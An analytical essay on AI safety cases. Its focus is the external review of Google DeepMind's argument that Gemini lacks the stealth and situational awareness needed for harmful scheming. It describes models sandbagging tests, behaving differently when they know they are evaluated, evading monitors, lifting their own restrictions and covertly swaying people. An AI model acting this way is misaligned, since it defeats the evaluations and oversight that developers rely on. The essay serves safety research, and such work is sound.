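# Restructuring an AI safety case when a prerequisite mixes ability and tendency

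## Safety cases and prerequisites that mix ability with tendency

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues step by step, and backs up with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of the term from a Ministry of Defence standard. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail, and developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun to adopt it. In the simplest kind of AI safety case, the developer argues that a model lacks some ability it would need to cause serious harm, and offers failed tests as evidence. That argument is weaker when the "ability" depends partly on what the model tends to do, because the model may fail a test that it is able to pass.

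### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules, which critics said did little to make developers assess the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

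Buhl and colleagues divide the document into four parts. The scope specifies the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their illustrative sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break each objective down into smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets it. The evidence (test results, expert judgement, records of how the developer works) supports the smallest claims. A reviewer must therefore separately check whether the claims imply that the objective is met and whether the evidence supports the claims.

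*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an argument about scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer does not endorse. The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm by scheming. Stealth is the ability to act against instructions without anyone noticing, under a given level of oversight. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. The second premise is that the model does not have both. The conclusion is that the model cannot cause unacceptable harm by scheming.

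Stealth and situational awareness are prerequisites in this argument, meaning that a system must have them before it can cause harm by a given route. The same layout also records defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if the developer left them unanswered. One listed defeater is that a misaligned model without situational awareness could still cause harm. Another is that the models in the supporting tests may not represent the most capable ones.

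No safety case removes every doubt. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. For safety-critical systems, they ask the developer either to answer each defeater (a reason to doubt the case) or to assess the remaining risk and get it accepted, rather than merely list the doubt.

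### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The standard names for the main AI safety arguments come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which introduces them with the question of why a robber won't steal a diamond.

- Perhaps the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Perhaps the robber is in jail. A control argument claims that safeguards around the system would prevent the harm even if it tried.
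- Perhaps the robber does not steal. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would not cause the harm even if it could. Some authors call this an alignment argument.

Clymer and colleagues add deference, which means relying on the verdict of a trusted AI adviser.

Their inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the model is on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) first lists the strategies that the model or its users could follow to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The developer shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations of them.

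That still leaves three claims to defend: that the fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the inability lasts through the whole deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real adversaries at finding strategies. The first claim concerns elicitation, the prompting, tools or training that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. It can also depend on the model's tendencies, since Clymer and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do, or even resist the fine-tuning.

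A control argument reuses most of this structure but takes the restrictions into account. The developer conservatively assumes that some models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them. A red team then tries to list these strategies and show that none would succeed with the safeguards in place. In both inability and control arguments, the developer assumes the worst about what the model would do and argues that the harm would not follow. Only a trustworthiness argument has good behaviour as a premise, which the developer has to support by testing the model in a wide variety of circumstances and showing that its good behaviour will persist in deployment.

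A tendency hidden in a prerequisite seriously weakens an inability argument, because the developer is then relying on the model to behave well, or at least to stay passive, without having argued that it will.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, because developers were already testing for dangerous abilities and their safety policies relied on the results. They did not expect this to last, because if capabilities keep growing, models will cross the thresholds for dangerous abilities. Developers will then have to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour, for which there were no well-established methods in 2024. The example argument about scheming relies partly on inability, but according to the 2026 paper, any future version is expected to drop that part.

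AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says that confidence should start to fall well before a model crosses a threshold. As scores approach the threshold, it matters more whether the tests capture the real risk, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. AISI also expects later safety arguments to keep some inability claims. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against human misuse still has to argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm intentionally. A mixed prerequisite can therefore cause problems at a score far below the threshold, even in an argument that is no longer called an inability argument.

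### Ability and tendency

Ability is what a system can do when it tries, and tendency is what it is disposed to do in given conditions. Much of the technical literature calls these capability and propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and stay neutral on whether models are agents in any deeper sense. Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room or when distracted, but he still has the skill. This is the distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it). Similarly, a language model that normally refuses a request may fulfil it after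 a jailbreak prompt (one written to get round its training), and it is hard to believe that the prompt created the ability.

A more formal way to separate the two comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from a standard formula in psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Tendencies do not work like that, since a system can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. So for a tendency they give each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

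P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between the limits. As U goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Suppose a model that prefers red is asked to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail, although the arithmetic is trivial. If the blue pot held $200, only a much stronger preference would make it fail. A tester who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model cannot compare two numbers.

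Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models while pushing their tendencies in either direction. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted results better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that tendency can drive test scores, but it doesn't show how much tendency matters in tests for dangerous abilities, because the four tendencies were colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, and the researchers deliberately made the tasks easy so that ability would not limit the results.

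### How a prerequisite comes to mix the two

A prerequisite is mixed if its presence or measurement depends on both ability and tendency. The mixing can happen in the test, the definition or the surroundings, and better testing helps much more with some of these than with others.

A model's tendencies can affect a test result even when the prerequisite is purely an ability. For example, a model may be able to find security flaws in code but deliberately underperform when tested, which is known as sandbagging. Refusals cause the same problem without deception, since a model's refusal to write an exploit is little evidence of whether it could write one. In principle, good enough elicitation would solve the problem.

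That would not solve the problem for situational awareness, because the problem there is the definition. According to Barrett and colleagues, the components in DeepMind's safety case are knowledge of relevant facts about language models and their deployment, the ability to use those facts as a means to an end, and seeking new information. The last is a behavior. If the tester tells the model to find out how its developer monitors it, success shows that it can, but not whether it would unasked. If the tester gives no such instruction and the model does nothing, it may lack the awareness, or it may have it and not have acted on it. Barrett and colleagues make this objection to the published tests, which record the model's actions rather than its knowledge.

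Whether a model is stealthy enough to cause harm depends partly on who is watching. The same model might slip a harmful change past a reviewer who skims a thousand lines an hour but fail against one who reads ten. Barrett and colleagues point out that where monitoring is ineffective, a model needs no stealth to cause harm. Tendency also matters. If a model never departs from its instructions, the reviewer has nothing to miss, and the model's clean record doesn't show how well it could hide. An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, has to hold without any restrictions on the model, so a claim that the model is not stealthy enough *for this level of oversight* is already partly a control argument. Barrett and colleagues had the same doubt about the case they reviewed, which its developer presented as an inability argument.

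### What a low score leaves open

A simple relation keeps these possibilities apart:

observed success rate = success rate when trying × try rate

The try rate is the share of test attempts in which the model applies its full ability. An inability argument depends on the success rate when trying, because the argument is about what would happen if the model did try. The tester sees only the product of the two rates.

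A model can score 10 per cent by always trying and succeeding one time in ten, or by trying one time in ten and succeeding every time it tries. A developer who infers low ability from this score therefore also needs evidence that the try rate was high.

The relation is simplified for exposition and assumes that a model never succeeds without trying. The observed rate also includes a second term, the success rate when the model is *not* trying multiplied by the share of attempts in which it does not try. Dropping that term is reasonable for a long task such as breaking into a server and erasing the traces, which hardly anyone completes by accident. It is a bad approximation for a multiple-choice test with four options, where a model that guesses blindly will still get about a quarter of the answers right. Harding and Sharadin give a clearer example, in which a model is told to answer 57 to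 everything and is then asked for 23 plus 34. It answers correctly but need not have done any addition.

Effort also comes in degrees. A model that applies half its ability counts as not trying under this definition, yet it may pass the easier tasks. Effort can also vary between tasks, which a single try rate doesn't show. If a model tries on the easy tasks and holds back on the hard ones, its success rate when trying describes only the easy ones. Finally, the try rate in the relation applies to the test, and the rate in deployment could be quite different, for instance if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them (evaluation awareness).

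A developer who finds a mixed prerequisite in an inability argument can repair the case in three ways:

- Keep the inability argument and add a safety margin, by acting at a test score well below the score at which harm is thought possible.
- Replace it with a control argument, by assuming that the model has the ability and will use it, and showing that the safeguards would still prevent the harm.
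- Argue about the tendency directly, by showing that the model would not cause the harm even if it could.

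## Checking whether an inability argument rests on a tendency

A reviewer can look for a hidden tendency in an inability argument in four steps.

1. List the prerequisites. Write down everything that a model must have, according to the developer, before it can cause the harm, and look for routes to the harm that bypass the list.
2. For each prerequisite, imagine a model that has the ability but is unwilling to show it, and ask whether that model would fail the test. If it would, a low score is evidence about ability and tendency together.
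3. Ask whether the claim would still hold if nobody were watching the model. If not, the developer is relying on oversight and has to show that the oversight works.
4. Write down the narrower claim that the evidence does support, including which model the developer tested, with what tools and under what instructions.

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming is a good case to try this on because the company published its reasoning and tests, and outsiders have since examined them in detail.

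### Google DeepMind's argument and tests

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out to show that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when Google used it internally. They had three threats in mind: the model might sabotage code, sabotage research or steer people into bad decisions. Theirs is the original version of the scheming argument described earlier: severe harm requires both top human-level stealth (S) and at least basic situational awareness (A), and the model lacks at least one of them. In symbols:

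harm → (S and A)
not (S and A)
therefore, no harm

Under the first premise, the model needs both stealth and awareness, so the developer only has to show that it lacks one. If the developer claims that it lacks both, the argument fails only if both claims are wrong. Suppose each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But if a single fact could invalidate both sets of tests, such as the model deliberately underperforming throughout, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this possibility as an open defeater, since both claims rest on the same method of testing.

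For evidence, Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They ran them on seven models, with 50 attempts each, and collected human baselines. The stealth tests involve tasks such as hiding the traces of an action, getting past an automated monitor or influencing somebody's decision. Most of the awareness tests set a task that the model can finish only by noticing something about its own set-up. Passing a test demonstrates the ability, so a pass counts against the claim of inability. The results were two passes out of five for stealth and three out of eleven for awareness, using pass thresholds that Phuong and colleagues described as somewhat arbitrary. They concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

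### The external review

The review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers check every claim, argument and piece of evidence and look for doubts, called defeaters, until no credible one could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic, made its own list of routes to harm and assessed the test results.

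The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the published conclusion does not follow, not that severe harm will happen. In the first, the team argues that the test results cannot show that the model lacks the two abilities. In the second, it disputes the reliance on human oversight. The third concerns everything around the product. A good test result is weak evidence about next month's version if nobody controls changes to the model, if the model could have tampered with the testing software, or if commercial pressure can override the people responsible for safety.

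The reviewers also called the tests thoughtful and the decision to release them commendable. They found the case more explicit about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. Google DeepMind had already identified many of the defeaters the reviewers listed. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and did not single out the company.

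It is debatable whether the reviewers applied the right standard. They judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. This matters because open defeaters are normal in a research sketch but a serious problem in a document that somebody relies on to deploy a model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and attaches no explicit risk acceptance criteria to it, which sounds more like research than approval to deploy. But the reviewers point out that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case.

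Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, so the company still regards the pair as worth measuring. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates that version to 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, so it is not a response to the review.

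### Are these the right prerequisites?

Researchers differ on what scheming requires. Meinke (2025), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, names goal-directedness, situational awareness and the ability to conclude that deception serves the model's goals. The list leaves out stealth, presumably because a model that schemes clumsily is still scheming. Phuong and colleagues, by contrast, asked what would make scheming dangerous. Goal-directedness is at least partly a tendency, so a developer who started from Meinke's list would have a mixed prerequisite before running any tests.

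The first premise of Google DeepMind's case is false if a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities, or neither. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth might talk employees into reducing oversight. If either ability alone is enough, "both" in the first premise becomes "at least one", and the developer has to show that the model lacks both stealth and awareness. The reviewers recommend rewriting the argument this way. It would then fail if the developer were wrong about either ability, whereas the current version is meant to hold even if the developer is wrong about one.

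Other routes start with a human mistake. For example, someone might run a test in a badly isolated environment and give the agent far too much access, or an engineer might let a coding agent change the settings of a live service and a colleague might approve the change without seeing the risk. Stealth and situational awareness would help the model in these cases, but the reviewers do not consider either necessary.

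They also cite two real accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident required anything like expert concealment. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its losses fall well short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which CrowdStrike's losses exceed. Google DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

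I think the premise still fails, even though both were accidents and the case is about scheming. A scheming model could submit the same kind of change on purpose, and it would only need to get one past an ordinary review.

### Would a capable but unwilling model fail?

In the stealth tests, the tester tells the model to be stealthy, which makes covert action part of the assigned task. The observed success rate is the success rate when trying multiplied by the try rate. A cooperative model will try every time if instructed, so its observed rate will be close to its success rate when trying. Without the instruction, an honest model would score zero however good it was at hiding things. The instruction is also conservative in one respect, because the model doesn't have to work out for itself that stealth would be useful.

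But following instructions is a tendency too. The model may refuse, make a half-hearted attempt or sandbag. Google DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a defeater, but the reviewers found no technique for ruling it out and no estimate of how much it could change the results. The inability claim has to hold even if the model is misaligned, but a misaligned model might not do what the tester asks, which would make the test uninformative.

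Running the test many times does not solve this. If a model fails 50 independent attempts out of 50, its success rate on the test is probably below about 6 per cent, since a model with a 6 per cent success rate would fail all 50 only about one time in twenty. That result limits the product of the two rates but not either rate separately, and a model that is trying to fail will also fail the next 500 attempts.

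It is also hard to guess the try rate from whether the model recognises the test. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions even when it explicitly reasons that its environment is contrived, and links this to the model treating the environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. Given the same instruction, a model that sees a stealth test as a game may well try hard, which would be good for the measurement, while one that sees it as an alignment test may hold back.

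The same method doesn't work for the awareness tests, because if the tester told the model which feature of its set-up was getting in the way, the model would have nothing left to notice. Instead, the tester gives the model a task and relies on its pursuit of that task to bring out the awareness. In nine of the eleven tests, the model has to realise that it cannot complete the task without modifying a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

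A model might notice the restriction and leave the file alone because nobody gave it permission to change it. This model could have excellent situational awareness and still fail nine of the eleven tests purely because it is well behaved.

This is why Barrett and colleagues argue that the tests measure agency and not awareness. To pass, the model must know something about its situation, decide to act on it, keep going when the obvious approach fails and use the tools competently. A failure doesn't show which of these was missing. The reviewers note that Google DeepMind neither examined the model's internal states nor used techniques for eliciting latent abilities, either of which might have helped to distinguish between the explanations.

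If a model is unable to edit a configuration file, it is reasonable to argue that it is unlikely to sabotage Google, whatever it knows. The safety case should then name the missing ability, which is persistence or skill with tools, and argue that the model will continue to lack it. If the model could have edited the file but didn't, the argument fails.

The reviewers also argue that relying on a low score is circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on a test of awareness, so a developer who trusts the low score is already assuming that the model lacks awareness. I find this convincing for strong models but less so for weak ones. A model that cannot work out what a test is for cannot underperform strategically, and a developer might be able to show that a model has this limitation without relying on the test score. This defence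 becomes weaker as models improve, which is when the developer needs it most.

### Would the claim hold without oversight?

The case sets the threshold at *top human-level* stealth. Phuong and colleagues chose this level, reasoning that oversight of human employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. If AI systems face comparable oversight and resemble people in the relevant ways, they would need to be about as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm.

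Let s be the model's stealth, and let s*(o) be the least stealth with which it could cause severe harm under oversight o. The claim is then:

s < s*(o), where o is the oversight inside Google

Without oversight, s*(0) = 0 and the claim is false for every model, so no argument about stealth can strictly be an inability argument.

In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues argue that what Google DeepMind described as an inability case was in fact a control case, because it relied on assumptions about oversight. Others therefore cannot simply reuse the case, since a customer gets the model but not the oversight that makes the claim true. The original claim's reference to a model "in deployment Y" also suggests a control case. The reviewers understood Google DeepMind to have worded the claim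 broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned.

The relabelling fits the stealth half of the case better than the awareness half. If a model without basic situational awareness could not cause severe harm anywhere, that would be an inability argument, sufficient without the stealth tests. But there is little support for that premise. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind cited two works for the need for awareness. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but gives no amount. The other also discusses alignment failures that require none. Prompts, stored memory and retrieved documents can also give a deployed model much of the knowledge it would otherwise have to work out. The awareness a model needs of its own therefore depends on what its users let it see, and limits on that access are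 safeguards too.

Once oversight is a premise, the developer must provide evidence for it. The reviewers wanted to know who checks the model's work, who can block it, how fast they can step in and how they would shut the model down. The paper refers only to "default" oversight and doesn't make clear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The case cites "threat modelling and examples" to support the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

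Oversight designed for employees may also work less well on AI systems, which act faster, produce more than people can realistically read, and may have skills that their reviewers cannot follow. Many copies of one model may share the same flaw. Google DeepMind's own results give some cause for concern. In its test of influencing decisions, models swayed people 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. When Barrett, Bloomfield and their later co-authors tried to adapt the case for a fictional robotics company, they withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people.

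A true inability case would be very useful to a company that builds on someone else's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is pessimistic about getting one for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The claim the evidence does support

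To weigh the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory. For a claim C and evidence E, it compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The larger this ratio, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim. A hidden tendency raises the denominator, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. Let C be "the model lacks situational awareness" and E be "the model fails the tests", and suppose a model without awareness fails 95 per cent of the time. If a model with awareness would fail only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9.5, and somebody who started at even odds should now be about 90 per cent confident in C. But if an aware model would often leave the configuration file alone, and so fail 60 per cent of the time, the same scores give a ratio of about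 1.6 and a confidence of about 61 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrative. The reviewers gave none, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. They used a verbal scale that runs from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and reached these judgements:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability in question | Moderate | Weak |
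| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

I would treat these as informed opinions. The two team members who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but said the outputs were not directly useful. "Moderate" support for the claim that the model does worse than people at stealth also seems generous. The human baselines were few and noisy, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that the model did better than people on two of the five tests. Most of the support comes from the tests of hiding traces and evading a monitor. The reviewers thought two of the other three tests counted weakly against the claim.

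The verdicts about deployment are weak in large part because Google DeepMind tested only the language model. The reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployed system has eleven components, including the model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. A model that fails in a single session might learn about its surroundings over many sessions. The software around it might also chain together steps that each look innocent, so that the whole system conceals something the model could not have concealed alone.

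With all this in mind, a defensible version of the claim might read:

> Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth when told to be stealthy, and did not reliably discover and remove hidden restrictions on its work. These results apply to single sessions with the prompts and tools used in these tests, which did not check for sandbagging.

This is a much weaker claim than "could not cause severe harm", but it is still useful. To support the stronger claim, the developer needs further premises about the model's effort, the surrounding software and the oversight, with evidence for each. The argument also needs an expiry date. Google DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was not tied to anything measurable. They were especially concerned because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth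 make a model more useful, so the developer will be trying to improve them.

### What if the model never uses the ability?

A reader might object that an ability the model never uses does no harm, so the developer need not care whether a low score reflects inability or unwillingness.

The objection is right that a model without the motivation to scheme may never do so, however capable it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* discusses guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behaviour.

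The claim that a model never uses an ability is about tendency. A developer who answers a doubt about ability by saying that the model won't try has switched from an inability argument to a trustworthiness argument, which the test results were not collected to support. "Never" is also a strong claim, since a model that misuses an ability in one task out of 100,000 will do so about ten times a day if it handles a million tasks a day.

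The developer also cannot use the low scores as evidence of good behaviour, because a model that is unwilling to pass a stealth test can get the same score for different reasons. It may have refused to deceive anyone, which is mildly reassuring, or it may have hidden its ability so that the developer would deploy it, which is about the worst possible explanation.

So the claim needs its own tests, and the available ones do not support "never". *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes simulated tasks designed to reveal whether Gemini models would sabotage their users' or developer's work. It reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the automated tester was trying to provoke it. These rates come from artificial scenarios and do not measure how often a model would cause severe harm in real use, but they do show that good behaviour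 cannot be assumed without evidence.

Even a rate close to zero in tests may not hold in real use. The Decoder reported on a joint study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert actions in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models knowing they were in a test. A developer who relies on the model's restraint has to show that it would continue when the model believes the situation is real.

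## Keeping the inability argument by adding a safety margin

The simplest repair is to add a safety margin, so that the developer acts well before the test score reaches the level at which harm is thought possible. The developer might run more tests, add safeguards or delay the release.

To place the dangerous score, AISI recommends looking at the easiest harmful actions, since a system that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. The margin then has to allow for four ways in which the model could be more dangerous than its score suggests:

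- The testers may have missed the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability.
- After release, other people may build better tools around it or fine-tune it.
- The next version may be much better. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, warn that capabilities often emerge suddenly.
- The model may have held back during the test.

Missed prompts, later tools and growth all mean extra ability, so the developer can subtract an allowance for each. Held-back effort shrinks the whole score, so the developer has to multiply by the try rate instead:

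action score = try rate × (dangerous score − allowance for elicitation and tools − allowance for growth)

Suppose harm becomes possible at a success rate of 60 per cent, better prompts and tools could add 10 points, and the next version could add another 15. The developer can then accept an ability of at most 35 per cent today. If the model always tries, the developer should act when its score reaches 35 per cent. If it tries half the time, the developer should act at 17.5 per cent, and if it tries one time in ten, at 3.5 per cent. If it never tries, the threshold is zero, so even a score of zero is not reassuring.

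### The thresholds for stealth and situational awareness

Phuong and colleagues turned their argument about scheming into a numerical rule. The argument holds for the tested model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes either fewer than nine of the eleven awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. A model passes an awareness test by succeeding in more than 20 per cent of attempts, and a stealth test by beating the average result of the top half of the people who tried it.

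This rule already contains some margin. The safety case is about stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability, but beating the top half is easier, so a model should start passing tests before it reaches the level that the researchers consider dangerous. They chose the top half because their samples were small (five people on two of the tests). They also aimed the tests at a fairly low level of ability, so failing would be strong evidence of inability, though passing is only weak evidence of danger.

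Because the constants are somewhat arbitrary, Phuong and colleagues tried other values, none of which came close to invalidating the argument. The best model would have passed four awareness tests instead of three with a pass mark of 10 per cent, and two with a pass mark of 40 per cent. Changing the stealth thresholds could have given one or three stealth passes instead of two.

That is reassuring about the pass marks but not about the threshold of nine passes. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at around nine, and a threshold of six would have been about as easy to defend. Counting passes may also exaggerate how far a model is from the threshold, because the awareness tests overlap so much that one advance could let a model pass several at once.

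### How much of the margin is left

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) records that the model passed three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The company had dropped one of the original five stealth tests, so if the 80 per cent rule still applies, a model now has to pass all four to reach the threshold.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time on three awareness tests that no earlier model could solve consistently. The best scores in the original study were 0, 1 and 15 per cent. One test requires the agent to notice and lift a cap on the length of its output, and another requires it to reduce how often a human must approve its actions.

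The company reported that the model performed inconsistently on the other awareness tests and stayed below the alert threshold. It did not report how many tests the model passed in total, but if the threshold is still nine, the number is between three and eight.

| Model | Awareness tests passed | Stealth tests passed | Further awareness passes needed to reach nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original study | 3 of 11 | 2 of 5 | 6 |
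| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 to 8 of 11 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | 1 to 6 |

The three tests that Gemini 3 Pro passed were probably different ones. If Gemini 3.1 Pro still passes those, it passes six tests in total, and another jump of the same size would take it to nine. Some of the gain may come from the company testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. But attackers and ordinary users can also use more computation, so a margin has to allow for that.

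A margin that looked wide in 2025 may therefore cover only one or two more releases. It also has to cover models that Google DeepMind does not test in full. For example, the safety section of *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers back to the company's evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once a model passes nine awareness tests, the inability argument depends entirely on its stealth half, which holds only if human oversight works.

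### Alert thresholds in company policies

Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than these levels. The gap, which the company calls a safety buffer, is mainly meant to cover capability growth between regular tests. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it builds before the next test will reach the critical level.

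The company allows for weak tests separately, by adding a safety margin when it decides whether a model has reached a critical level. The margin accounts for the limits of its threat modelling and evaluations. If the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the level, it applies safeguards as though it had. Held-back effort could count as one of those limits, but the company describes the margin only in words, so readers cannot work out what try rate it would cover.

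Google DeepMind's cyber tests show how a developer can respond when a model uses up its buffer. On a set of twelve hard problems, Gemini 2.5 models solved six and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, which put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. The company then tested it on thirteen problems that were more realistic, each a simulated attack with several stages, and it completed none. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level and released it with continued safeguards.

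Under version 3.1, the company may also update an alert threshold if a model crosses it but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. If progress is too fast for the existing buffer, the company may adjust thresholds or test more often.

Something similar has already happened with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025. Later that year, after Google DeepMind revised its framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it, although it scored notably higher on a benchmark about cloning DNA. Google DeepMind describes the revised threshold as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, since the older tests mainly measured capability in isolation, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revised threshold is better or just looser.

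The current policy is less definite than the original rule on stealth and situational awareness. It now covers both under a *tracked* level, which belongs to a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. The company promises to test how close a model is to this level, but it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections as their models improved, and Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sees two of these decisions as signs that inability arguments are becoming less viable. Anthropic moved Claude Opus 4 to a stricter safety level because of its capabilities in areas related to weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI added monitors that screen GPT-5's output for dangerous biological and chemical information.

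### How much held-back effort a margin can cover

The relation between ability and observed success makes it possible to calculate how much effort a margin needs. Phuong and colleagues used the Wilson method, a standard way to put limits on a success rate. When a model fails every attempt, the upper 95 per cent limit is:

3.84 / (number of attempts + 3.84)

For the 50 attempts at each test, this is about 7.1 per cent. (The rougher figure of 6 per cent given earlier comes from a one-sided calculation.) This is a limit on *observed* success. To get a limit on ability, the developer has to divide it by the try rate:

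highest plausible ability = 7.1% / try rate

If the model tried in every attempt, its ability is probably below 7.1 per cent. If it tried in half the attempts, the limit is about 14 per cent. To keep the limit below the 20 per cent pass mark, the developer has to show that the model tried in more than about 36 per cent of attempts, because 7.1 divided by 0.36 is just under 20. If it tried in 10 per cent of attempts, the limit is about 71 per cent, which is too high to support a claim of inability.

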